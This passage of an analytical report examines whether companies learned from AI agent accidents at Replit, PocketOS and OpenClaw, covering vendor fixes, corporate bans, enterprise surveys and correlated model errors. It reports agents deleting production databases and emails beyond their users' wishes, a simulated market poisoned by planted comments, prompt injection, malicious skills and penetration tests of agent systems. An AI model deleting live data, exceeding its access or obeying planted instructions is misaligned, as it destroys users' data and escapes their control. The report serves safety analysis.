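Using several different models helps less than we might expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's decisions that responded sensibly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar the rest was. If the average correlation between these leftovers is ρ, each has variance σ², and N agents trade, the variance of their average is

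(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more agents join, because their individual errors cancel out, while the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of a single model, σ², at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010, so adding more models can at best roughly halve the variance. A hundred of these models would have nearly fifty times the variance of a hundred fully independent agents.

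They also found that pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and that whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, better models could make any one agent less likely to fail but make it more likely that many fail together. However, the evidence is thin. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty.

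A second experiment put agents into a simulated market. When they had accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as more agents traded, so their similar behaviour helped. Then every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In an all-agent market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. This was a harsh test, because the false comments were unanimous and explicitly told the agents to use the lower estimate, while real traders have more varied sources. But an attacker trying to mislead many companies' agents at once would try to create these conditions.

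Narrow permissions would have prevented the early accidents and would also limit the damage from thousands of hijacked agents. But they would have prevented little of the damage in the simulated market, which agents caused by placing permitted trades.

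## Whether lessons spread through products and rules

A firm can become safer without learning anything itself. When Railway made deletions through its API reversible, the change also protected customers who had never heard of PocketOS and those who had blamed the accident on a careless startup. Regulators can also influence many firms at once by requiring a safeguard, insurers by making it a condition of cover, and analyst firms by advising clients not to install a product.

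Lessons built into products and rules could matter more than what firms learn from one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 companies use the same host and each expects agents' deletions to cost it $500 a year, for a total of $5 million. If a tenth of them read about an accident and remove the risk completely, the total falls by $500,000. If the host adds an undo period that removes 60% of the harm for everyone, it falls by $3 million. But the companies then depend on the host to notice the problem, and if it doesn't, nearly all of them stay exposed.

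### Evidence from airlines

Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied how large airlines around the world learned from serious failures between 1981 and 2011. After such a failure, airlines try to learn from it themselves, while population-level actors draw their own lessons and press the airlines to act on them. Earlier research had mostly studied the airlines' own efforts. Madsen and Desai found that the outside pressure was a major driver of improvement, and that how quickly airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly population-level actors monitored them and how active those actors were.

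However, learning rates are hard to measure, and any estimate for airlines that relies on running totals of past failures has the same weakness as Madsen and Desai's rocket study. Countries with strong regulators may also have newer planes and better airports, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of monitoring.

The airline study's result is also about monitoring, and AI agents are monitored much less than planes are. An aviation authority can inspect an airline and ground its fleet. Railway can change its own API but can't make a customer remove a token from a file, and Gartner can only give advice. So the study supports the general idea that outside bodies can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that vendors and analysts can replace a regulator.

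### Replit's separate databases

According to SaaStr, Replit announced its main fix within 72 hours of the incident there. Each app would have separate databases for development and live data, and the agent would work only on the development database by default. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the change started as a beta feature and applied to all new apps.

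But Replit was already introducing separate development and production databases two months before Lemkin lost his records, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025) of a post that Replit published on May 15. Replit (2025) described that week's release as "all about safety and security". Replit therefore seems to have learned little about the hazard itself from the accident, which probably made the fix more urgent and helped make it a default.

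New apps now get the protection automatically. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app with any development data creates a production database that the agent cannot modify. For most apps, the agent can still view live data through a read-only copy.

Older apps waited longer for separate production databases. In June 2026, Replit was still telling owners of apps on its older database system to switch one on themselves when they published, although SaaStr had understood that Replit would migrate existing apps without their owners having to do anything. Some apps that users had copied from other apps shared a database with the original. Replit set June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's accident, as the date for shutting down these shared databases. The shutdown was meant to protect data, but Replit warned that owners who did not update their apps first risked downtime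 and permanent data loss.

This gap should shrink, because Replit upgrades an older app's development database when its owner opens the app, and apps on the newer system get a production database when they are published. An app that nobody opens may keep the old arrangement longer, but an agent is unlikely to be working on it.

Separating the databases also leaves one way for the agent to affect live data. If the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes the same column, and everything in it, from the live one. Replit flags such changes, offers a test on a copy of the live data and waits for the user's approval. These steps would stop an experienced engineer from making most mistakes, but they offer less protection to someone who chose Replit because they can't code and who doesn't know what the column was for.

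The separation applies to databases that Replit manages. Its documentation warns that some apps use an outside database, and a company using one would have to restrict the agent's access itself. Enforcing a code freeze like Lemkin's also remains a problem. SaaStr welcomed a new mode for discussing plans without changing anything, but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### Railway's undo period

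Railway moved faster, and its changes are more clearly connected to the accident. PocketOS lost its database on April 24, 2026. By May 1, Railway had announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API could be undone within 48 hours, citing an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, according to Abdelwahab. Every customer got these changes automatically.

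Yet Railway had received a warning eleven days before the PocketOS accident. In *Postgress volume lost*, an April 13 post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and using the same API to delete the wrong one, which held the company's production data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website.

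So at least one person at Railway understood the gap and treated it as documented behaviour. The thread does not show whether the customer got the data back, and outsiders can't know whether anyone at Railway was already working on a fix. But the obvious difference between the two cases is that Crane's post went viral. Railway then changed the default within a week. If vendors respond mainly to embarrassment, they will learn little from accidents that customers report quietly.

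Customers also drew different lessons from Crane's post. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person reported adding another backup to a project after reading Crane's post. Another thought people should be fine as long as they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The undo period protects both people, although the first response is vicarious learning and the second is close to distancing.

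If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48-hour undo period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff at an ordinary office return to work. The company's service can also go down before the volume is restored. The undo period reduces the harm from a deletion more than the likelihood of one, and it doesn't protect against an agent that copies or overwrites customers' records without deleting the volume.

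Railway hasn't removed the overly powerful token either. Abdelwahab promised only to review how users choose a token's scope. Railway's *Public API* documentation still describes an account token that can do anything its owner can do, across all their projects. In August, Railway introduced a beta feature called Access Groups (*Changelog #0303*, 2026), which lets administrators decide which projects a group of people can use. This should also narrow those people's account tokens, since a token has no more access than its owner. But the feature is for Enterprise workspaces, so small companies on cheaper plans don't get it. And an engineer who has to manage the production database can presumably still create a token that can delete it.

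Railway also encourages customers to use its own agent, which Abdelwahab says holds destructive operations for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that an "integrated AI agent" had deleted a production database's disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody from Railway replied in the thread. The customer may not have meant Railway's agent, and the safeguard may not have existed at the time, so the report is at most a reason to test the safeguard.

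### OpenClaw's new controls

OpenClaw's developers started from a worse position than Railway. Steinberger admitted that the project had grown beyond what he could maintain alone, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs*. Many users also run the software on their own machines, so nobody can change it for everyone overnight, the way Railway changed its API.

The developers had still added a good deal of protection by February 2026, when a team at IBM Research examined the code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) lists several controls on who can give the agent orders: device pairing for the control page, pairing for people who send it private messages, and a list of those who may use it in group chats. Together with the password requirement, these address the exposed control pages more directly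 than any warning to users could. OpenClaw can also run tools in an isolated container, and it checks skills for malicious code.

A later fix addresses something closer to Summer Yue's accident. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) describes this fix, which displays pending actions in OpenClaw's control page and requires explicit approval. The fix would have helped Yue only if it covered deletions in her email account and she had kept it on.

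Users get such fixes if they install or update to a recent version. Even then, the main session runs outside the container by default and typically has all its owner's privileges. Someone who hijacks the agent could in principle make it switch off its protections. Eykholt and colleagues also found the access rules hard to understand, because different rules can apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool. They worry that users will weaken the rules to get their work done, as many did with the original network setting.

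| Change | Who gets it automatically | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replit separates development and live databases | Owners of new apps, when they publish | A user approves a harmful change to the live database's structure |
| Railway makes API deletions reversible for 48 hours | All customers | An agent finds a token that can delete data, and nobody notices in time |
| OpenClaw adds pairing and a password requirement | Users who install or update to a recent version | The agent misuses its owner's privileges |

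All three vendors reduced the damage a known mistake can do, but a customer's forgotten token can still cause harm, which matters to a large firm with thousands of them.

### Outside responses to OpenClaw

While OpenClaw's developers were adding controls, other organisations tried to block the tool, sell easier access to it or build a safer version.

Gartner called OpenClaw's security risk "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard. It warned that an attacker who compromised one unapproved copy could gain keys to many other services. The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reports that Gartner urged administrators to remove it. Gartner later said that blocking agents isn't a long-term solution, which is consistent with this advice because a firm can reject one insecure product and approve another. The advice helps only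 firms that follow it and can find the copies their employees have installed.

The Information reports that government agencies and state-owned companies in China warned employees not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Employers have more authority over their staff than analysts have over clients, so the warnings may have reduced use in those offices. They didn't apply to private firms, and employees who obeyed could still run the agent at home.

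Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud in China and DigitalOcean in the US offered one-click installation of OpenClaw. A rented server can be safer than an office laptop, because it holds none of the laptop's files. But one-click installation also attracts people who lack the skill to secure the agent, and Steinberger had warned such people not to use it. The effect depends on whether the provider's standard installation has a strong password, receives updates and restricts access to the control page, because thousands of customers get the same setup.

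Several companies promised versions fit for business. According to The Information, the chipmaker Nvidia was developing an open-source agent platform called NemoClaw, the search company Perplexity announced its own version, and the startup Genspark launched one called Genspark Claw. Genspark gives each user a virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud for $80 or $140 a month. If the agent writes bad code or downloads malware, the user can wipe that computer and start again.

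Isolation of this kind protects the user's own machine, but it wouldn't have protected Yue's inbox. The agent had permission to change her email account, so it could also have deleted her emails from a rented computer. A one-click installation wouldn't have helped her either, and a rule about office devices wouldn't have applied to a personal Mac mini. Gartner's advice would have saved the emails, but she couldn't have used the tool at all. Read-only access would have let her use the tool and keep her emails, but that decision belongs to the user or the email provider, not to the cloud companies or Genspark.

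### Products can also spread flaws

Both lessons and mistakes spread through products because many firms use the same code. Eykholt and colleagues write that companies' proprietary agents are often inspired by or forked from open-source projects. A fork is a copy of a project's code that its new owners develop separately. It starts with all the original's flaws, and later fixes to the original don't reach it until somebody adds them.

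The same team had tested two proprietary agent systems in 2025. One helped programmers fix bugs in code on GitHub, and the other let customers design their own agents. The testers got control of parts of the computer systems that ran them, even though both developers had stricter reviews than a typical open-source project. In the bug-fixing service, an outsider with permission only to comment on a project could corrupt the agent's proposed fixes, and the testers could also reach copies of other customers' code. In the agent builder, data from one session remained available in later ones, so one customer might have seen another's data.

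The developers' explanations resemble accounts of what happened at PocketOS. The bug-fixing team thought that a user who asked the agent to look at a problem had consented to everything it did next. The team relied on lists of permitted and forbidden commands, which had gaps, much as Crane's written rules did. It also assumed that cloud systems secure enough for ordinary software would be secure enough for an agent. The monitoring missed the attack because the agent's commands came from inside the company.

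These results are good evidence that professional review doesn't prevent such weaknesses, but weak evidence that proprietary agents inherit them from open-source ones. Eykholt and colleagues do not measure how many proprietary agents descend from open-source projects. The tests took place in 2025, and OpenClaw came out only that November, so its code is very unlikely to have caused the problems. The file-browsing tools in the bug-fixing agent resembled those of OpenHands, an older open-source project, but this doesn't show that anyone copied a flaw, since the teams may have made the same mistakes independently. Two systems are also too few to show what is typical.

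Shared add-ons are a more direct route. Security Boulevard reports that the security company Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, confirmed that 76 were malicious, and found critical security flaws in 534, or 13.4%. Programmers who use other coding agents, including Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, also get skills there. So a firm that bans OpenClaw but lets its engineers install these skills still has some of the risk.

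Copying can also help a firm if the copy is safer than the original, as Microsoft's OpenClaw-based Scout may be. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made isolated environments that any developer can add with a few lines of code. If many products used the same environment, their developers wouldn't all have to become experts in securing agents, but they would all depend on that environment's quality.

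### What the incident records miss

Vendors, regulators and insurers can only act on the accidents they know about. Airlines have a large advantage here. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022), programmes in the US, in Europe and at the airlines' international trade association pool and analyse data from many operators. With data on uneventful flights as well as accidents, analysts can estimate how often a problem occurs and notice a trend before a crash.

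Most public records of AI accidents start with a news story or a complaint. The SaaStr entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, could lead a reader to conclude that Lemkin never got his records back.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents. In its entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, the summary and the explanation of why the case counts as an incident are both AI-generated. The entry groups together software vulnerabilities, malicious skills and company bans, although these have different causes and a ban isn't an accident. The only type of harm it lists is to human or fundamental rights, so a firm searching by type of harm for stolen credentials might miss it. The entry is a useful pointer to news coverage, but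 counting such entries isn't a reliable way to estimate how often agents fail.

Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. They used two language models to pick out likely security reports, which people then checked. They also reviewed 358 issues with a security label on the project's GitHub page. After removing vague or irrelevant items, they had 162 posts and 180 issues, and they classified the problems using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They counted a report once for each weakness it described, so the total came to 521.

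Access problems, such as an open control page or an agent with overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of the total. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4% and injection, which includes planted instructions, for 16.7%. The advice in the Reddit comments fits this pattern, with 27% of 543 suggestions about limiting access and 17% about isolating the agent. Akhond and colleagues see this repeated advice as a sign that users are making up for weak built-in safeguards, and want developers to build these controls into the product.

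The percentages describe what people reported, which may differ from what actually goes wrong. Missing logs and other monitoring problems made up only 3.5% of the total, but users without logs are less likely to notice a failure. The language models may also have missed some reports. Akhond and colleagues checked several hundred of the posts that the models had discarded and found no mistakes. But the models discarded more than 20,000 posts, and these checks can't rule out an error rate of half a percent. That would mean over a hundred missed posts, compared with the 162 they kept.

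They also acknowledge that their sources may leave out companies' own deployments, private reports to developers and failures that nobody noticed. These cases matter most for mainstream firms. According to ITPro, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point hinted after the PocketOS accident that many more such incidents were happening quietly inside large companies. He may be right, but he offered no figures, and his company sells security products.

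These records don't include the number of agents that ran without trouble, and they rarely include the cost of the damage, so nobody can use them to calculate harm per deployment or tell whether Railway's undo period reduced it. Railway could publish how many volumes its customers delete through the API each month and how many they restore. Many restorations would show that the undo period was saving data, and that agents or people were still deleting the wrong things.

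## How large firms changed their use of agents

Some companies banned OpenClaw before its best-known accident, in which Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails in February 2026. On January 26, Jason Grad, who runs the internet proxy startup Massive, told his 20 employees to keep the tool off company hardware and away from accounts linked to their work. None of them had installed it yet. Wired described this ban and several others in February, and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of its report.

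So at least some firms will act on a risk before anyone gets hurt. It is harder to establish whether large firms changed how they use agents in general, and whether other people's accidents contributed to any change.

### Bans and isolated trials

At Valere, which works on software for clients including Johns Hopkins University, an employee posted about OpenClaw on January 29 in a chat channel for new technology. The company's president quickly banned OpenClaw. A Meta executive, who spoke to reporters anonymously, told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

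Some much larger organisations also restricted OpenClaw. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had done so by early February. In March, China sent notices warning government agencies and the largest banks against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that some recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some of the bans also covered personal phones on the company's network. The reports about China rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them.

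A few of the smaller companies later tried OpenClaw in isolation. A week after Valere's ban, its chief executive, Guy Pistone, let the research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws. The researchers advised limiting who can give it orders and protecting its control panel with a password. They also wrote that users must accept that planted instructions can trick it. Pistone gave a team 60 days to investigate safeguards. Attack of the Fanboy describes similar trials at Massive and at Dubrink, whose chief technology officer bought a separate machine for its trial.

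| Organisation | Restriction | Isolated trial | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive | Banned from company hardware and work accounts | Yes, on cloud machines | Unvetted and high-risk |
| Valere | Banned | Yes, on an old computer | Could reach cloud services and clients' data |
| Dubrink | Kept off company systems | Yes, on a separate machine | None reported |
| Meta (one team) | Banned from regular work laptops | None reported | Unpredictable, might breach privacy |
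| Naver, Kakao, Danggeun | Restricted inside the company | None reported | Kakao: to protect information assets |
| Chinese state-owned firms and agencies | Warned against it on office devices | None reported | Security |

Most of the stated reasons concern what the tool could access, which was also the main problem at Replit and PocketOS. But none refers to an accident at another company, and the first bans came too early to be a response to Yue's accident. Other users' problems may have contributed to the Chinese notices, which came after the reports about malicious skills and Yue's inbox.

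These cases can't show how common bans were. A company that ignored OpenClaw wouldn't have made the news, and Massive isn't a large firm. The Meta ban came from one executive speaking about his own team, so it may not have been company policy.

Meta kept pursuing this kind of agent. By March its employees were using an in-house tool called MyClaw, which had access to internal files and chat logs, according to The Next Web (2026). Gizmodo reports that Meta had tried to buy OpenClaw and was building a similar agent called Hatch. By August it planned to launch Hatch to consumers within weeks, according to The Information's *Ai Agent Hatch*. An in-house agent can be safer than an unvetted one because the company controls its credentials and can log what it does. However, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that one of Meta's own agents had played a part in a security incident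 by late March.

Massive told its staff to stay away from OpenClaw, but within a few weeks it was selling to OpenClaw users. After testing the tool, it had released ClawPod, a product that lets OpenClaw agents use its web services. This was consistent with Grad's policy to "mitigate first, investigate second". A count of bans in February would therefore overstate how many firms rejected the tool for good.

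### Shadow use and the 22% figure

A ban reduces a company's exposure only if employees obey it. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes its analyst's own temptation to hand over a pile of meeting requests and unread messages, and predicts that employees everywhere will feel the same. The Asia Business Daily reported that OpenClaw use in Korea was increasing even as more companies banned it.

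The most quoted figure on this, 22%, is often misquoted. It comes from Token Security, which sells software for controlling what agents can access. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) reported that 22% of the company's customers had employees who were actively using the tool. The figure is therefore a share of customer organisations, and one active employee was apparently enough for an organisation to be included.

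Business of Tech (2026) reported this as 22% of employees at customer companies. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* reported it as the share of OpenClaw installations that were unauthorised, although it also gives a version about customers. Suppose Token Security had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each. The original claim would be true if 22 of those customers had one user each, for a total of 22 users, whereas 22% of employees would be 22,000 users.

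Even the correct version of the figure is weak evidence about typical large firms. Companies that buy software to track agents may have more adventurous engineers than most, or more reason to worry. Balilti wrote only that these employees were "potentially" outside their security team's view, so some may have had permission. The figure also doesn't measure what the agents could access, which matters more than their number.

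The 22% figure also predates most of the known bans, so it can't be used to judge whether they worked. Balilti's page now has an October 2026 date, but *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported the same figure on January 29, after less than a week of analysis. Token Security could have tested whether the bans worked by repeating the count in April among the same customers and comparing those that had banned the tool with those that hadn't.

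Akamai (2026) reports that nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses corporate security, but its report covers AI tools in general, including browser extensions, so the figure doesn't measure such use of agents specifically.

### Changes to production without human approval

The most direct evidence that firms became more careful comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys its readers and panel members about agents. Plumb reports that, among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share who let agents make some production changes with only automated checks, or were building towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. In the same group, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

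The August survey had 140 respondents. About 16% of their organisations had no autonomous agents, so the 56% figure is based on roughly 118 people. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Chance could plausibly explain a 19-point fall only if July's sample had fewer than about 30 agent users.

But the two surveys had separate, self-selected groups of respondents, so we can't tell whether any particular company changed its mind. VentureBeat did check one difference between the groups, the share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases, which was 44% in July and 53% in August. In July these buyers were more permissive than respondents overall, so their larger share in August should have raised the figure slightly. Among these buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

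The August survey may simply have reached different kinds of firms. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely switch suppliers that fast. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) also describes an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, in which about two-thirds allowed such changes or were working towards them. If that survey used the same base, the series went from 67% to 75% and then to 56%. July's figure may have been unusually high, and a fall from 67% to 56% could just about be due to chance with samples this small.

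The 56% also combines the 32% that already allowed such changes with the 24% that were only building towards them. Dropping a plan is a much smaller change for a firm than starting to check its agents' work again. Spending plans barely changed. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31% in July.

Nothing in the survey connects the fall to incidents. The accidents at Replit and PocketOS and in Yue's inbox were all public before July, so respondents could have known about them in both months. Those accidents could explain the fall only if firms reacted after a delay.

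Respondents' own failures are a more natural explanation. In August, 61% of those whose organisations test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. In the survey of 157 enterprises the share was about half, though the question may have had a different base. But according to a summary of VentureBeat's July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, firms with such failures were the most likely to remove human review, which counts against this explanation. Their permissiveness may have come before the failures, because firms that already rely heavily on automated checks have more opportunities for a bad agent to get through.

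A survey from the same month, commissioned by Caylent, which sells cloud services and works with Anthropic, covered 200 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The 98% in the title of Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) are those who could name some conditions under which they would let agents change production autonomously. Even a very cautious executive could agree to that, for instance by requiring a tested undo function. But 59.5% also said their organisations already run agents autonomously in production, compared with VentureBeat's 32%. The questions were worded differently. Caylent's figure could include firms whose agents only read logs, whereas VentureBeat's counts only firms whose agents make changes that no person reviews.

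### Wider authority, late safeguards

Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026, suggests that firms are becoming more permissive. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

This is compatible with the fall that VentureBeat reported, because a company could let an agent sort support tickets on its own and still require an engineer to approve every production change. The two surveys' results are roughly similar for riskier work. About three in ten of Illumio's respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking, and 32% of VentureBeat's agent users already allow some unreviewed production changes.

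Removing an approval step doesn't always make an agent more dangerous. The expected harm may fall if the company also replaces the agent's broad access token with a narrow one. But most firms don't seem to put narrow permissions first. When Illumio asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which made it the least popular answer. Guardrails built into the AI itself, the kind of safeguard that failed at Replit and PocketOS, ranked near the top. However, respondents who chose containment from outside the agent, another popular answer, may have had narrow permissions in mind.

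Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara thinks companies avoid strict limits on an agent's access because they don't want to disrupt a useful agent. They plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". If he is right, permissions will tend to stay as broad as they were on the first day, when the company knew least about what the agent needed. He suggests starting with the one agent that can access data the company can't afford to lose, and listing the three or four things it has to do.

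Many firms also added safeguards late. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure, from 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. These results seem to count against the idea that firms learn before they deploy. But some of these firms may have deployed before the well-known accidents, and few people would describe themselves as fully prepared for anything.

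The evidence of caution is also too early to show how firms reacted to the PocketOS accident or to nearly all the publicity about OpenClaw. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study of agents that companies were already using, found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In January 2026, Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people checked more than two-thirds of agents' decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026). Replit's accident was already public, but firms may have kept people involved simply because the agents often made mistakes.

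More recently, Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals and found that about a quarter never let agents write new code. Agents more often look for the cause of a fault or adjust alerts. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) attributes this to how easily mistakes in those tasks can be undone. A bad alert setting takes a minute to reverse. A team could have worked out this sensible practice without hearing about Replit.

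### Withdrawn agents

About three-quarters of large enterprises have rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it, according to a survey of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a customer communications company. Nearly a third said the leading cause was exposed customer data, CX Dive reports. Another 22% blamed invented answers or risk to the brand, and 16% couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

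The share that had withdrawn an agent was higher among organisations with mature governance, at 81%. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, attributes this to better monitoring. Sinch has an interest in presenting withdrawals as healthy, but the explanation is plausible, because firms that notice more faults can withdraw more agents and still leave fewer faulty ones running. In an invented example, 60 of 100 careful firms have a faulty agent and 90% of those 60 notice, so they withdraw 54 agents and leave 6 faulty ones running. Of 100 careless firms, 80 have a faulty agent but only 40% of those 80 notice, so they withdraw 32 and leave 48 running.

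Well-governed firms may also have more agents. If each agent has a 20% chance of being withdrawn, a firm with five agents has a 67% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a firm with ten has an 89% chance, even if both monitor them equally well. To separate this explanation from better detection, Sinch would need to know how many agents each firm had and how long after a fault first appeared the firm withdrew the agent. A firm with better detection should withdraw its faulty agents sooner.

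More than three in five enterprises have agents live in production, which may be a smaller share than the three-quarters reported to have withdrawn one. Either some firms withdrew their only agent and haven't replaced it, or the three-quarters figure covers only firms that had deployed one. In either case, a withdrawal shows that a company reacted to its own agent, but not whether the replacement had narrower permissions.

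### Learning from one's own incidents

The withdrawals, like Samsung's ban on chatbots after its own leak, are at best examples of firms learning from their own experience. Evidence of learning from others' experience would have to come from firms that changed without having had any trouble themselves.

Three in four respondents to Illumio's survey reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter said an agent had reached data it shouldn't have seen. If one of their companies then narrowed its agents' permissions, it could have been reacting to its own experience, to the PocketOS incident or to both.

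The remaining 275 or so respondents reported no problem. They would be the best group for studying whether firms learn from others' failures, but some of them probably had problems and missed them. In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A firm that missed a problem because of poor logs would be counted as having had none. If such firms also have weak controls, including them would make firms with no problems seem to have learned less from others than they did.

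Massive is the clearest case of a firm that acted first. But Grad seems to have banned the tool because of its obvious risks, so the ban is better evidence of foresight than of learning from someone else's accident.

### Sponsors, definitions and baselines

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell products related to the survey's topic. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, and Monte Carlo sells tools for monitoring data and AI. Their numbers may still be accurate, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. Netskope (2026), a security company, reports that 73% of organisations have deployed AI tools but only 7% have governance that enforces policy in real time, and calls the difference a 66-point deficit. A company whose staff use a single chatbot could be among the 73% without needing the controls that Netskope sells.

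Survey questions also use different terms, including "AI", "AI tools" and "AI agents", and "autonomous" can mean that an agent works unattended or that nobody reviews what it changes. Answers also depend on people's jobs. In Monte Carlo's survey, 62% of leaders said they had automated rollbacks or kill switches for their agents, compared with 52% of the people who build agents. Surveys that mostly ask executives may therefore overstate how common safeguards are.

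Missing baselines are the most serious problem. Illumio's 70% relies on respondents' memory of what needed approval a year earlier. The 62% who deployed before setting up safeguards might be down from 80% the year before or up from 40%, so without an earlier figure, the number is consistent with all three views of what early failures do.

A few surveys repeat their questions every year. In Darktrace's, the share of organisations with a formal policy for deploying AI securely fell by eight percentage points to 37%, according to BriefGlance's *Darktrace Finds 76% of Security Pros Worry About AI Agent Risks*. This counts against the idea that firms became more careful, though a written policy is a weak safeguard. In Confluent's survey of IT leaders, use of agents on live data in production rose only from 29% to 32%, according to Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have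 stalled over data problems* (2026). But the obstacle respondents cited most often was a lack of skills and organisational readiness, so the slow growth doesn't show caution.

### Data that would show vicarious learning

Better evidence would come from records of what agents can do, taken before and after someone else's accident. For example, researchers could compare large firms that host some systems with Railway to similar firms that use other hosts, measuring the share of agents' access tokens that can delete production data. They would exclude every firm that had an incident of its own. The results might look like these invented ones.

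| Firms with no incident of their own | March 2026 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway customers | 20% | 11% | −9 points |
| Customers of other hosts | 20% | 16% | −4 points |

PocketOS lost its database in April, between the two measurements. The four-point fall among other hosts' customers could come from better products or from a general tightening, so the extra five-point fall among Railway customers would be the best estimate of what they learned from the accident because they shared a host with PocketOS. It would underestimate the accident's total effect if other hosts' customers had also read about PocketOS and checked their tokens. The researchers would also need data from several earlier months to check that the two groups weren't already diverging.

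Replacement of powerful account tokens is a better measure of whether Railway's customers learned anything than a fall in permanent data losses. Customers have to decide to replace a token, while the new undo period protects all of them whether or not they learned anything. July is a good time for the second measurement because it is before Railway introduced Access Groups in August, which can also narrow some tokens. A later measurement could still show whether the change lasted.

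According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the compliance company Vanta used its customers' login systems to track which software thousands of businesses used between February 2024 and April 2026, and how often they reviewed that software's security. Researchers could use those records to check whether firms started reviewing coding agents more often after the Replit accident in July 2025. But the records would probably miss an agent that an engineer runs on a personal laptop, and they don't show which databases an agent's token can delete. Token Security's software is designed to map that kind of access, so its customers' records, with names removed, would be a better source.

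## Whether large organisations repeat the early failures

By mid-2026, AI agents had contributed to incidents at Amazon and Meta, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The causes of these incidents are evidence about whether large organisations learned from the earlier failures involving Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw. If an agent did damage because it had too much access, the company failed to apply a lesson that was already available, but even a company that had studied all the early incidents might have had an accident with a new cause.

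The dates matter because a company that had an accident in December 2025 could have learned from Replit but not from PocketOS, which lost its database four months later. A repeated cause also doesn't show why the company missed the lesson. Its engineers may have dismissed the earlier accident, never heard of it, or planned to fix the problem later. And the test covers only organisations that failed. A bank that read about PocketOS, replaced its tokens and had no accident wouldn't appear in the news, so a few repeats can't show that large firms in general learned nothing.

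### Amazon's outages

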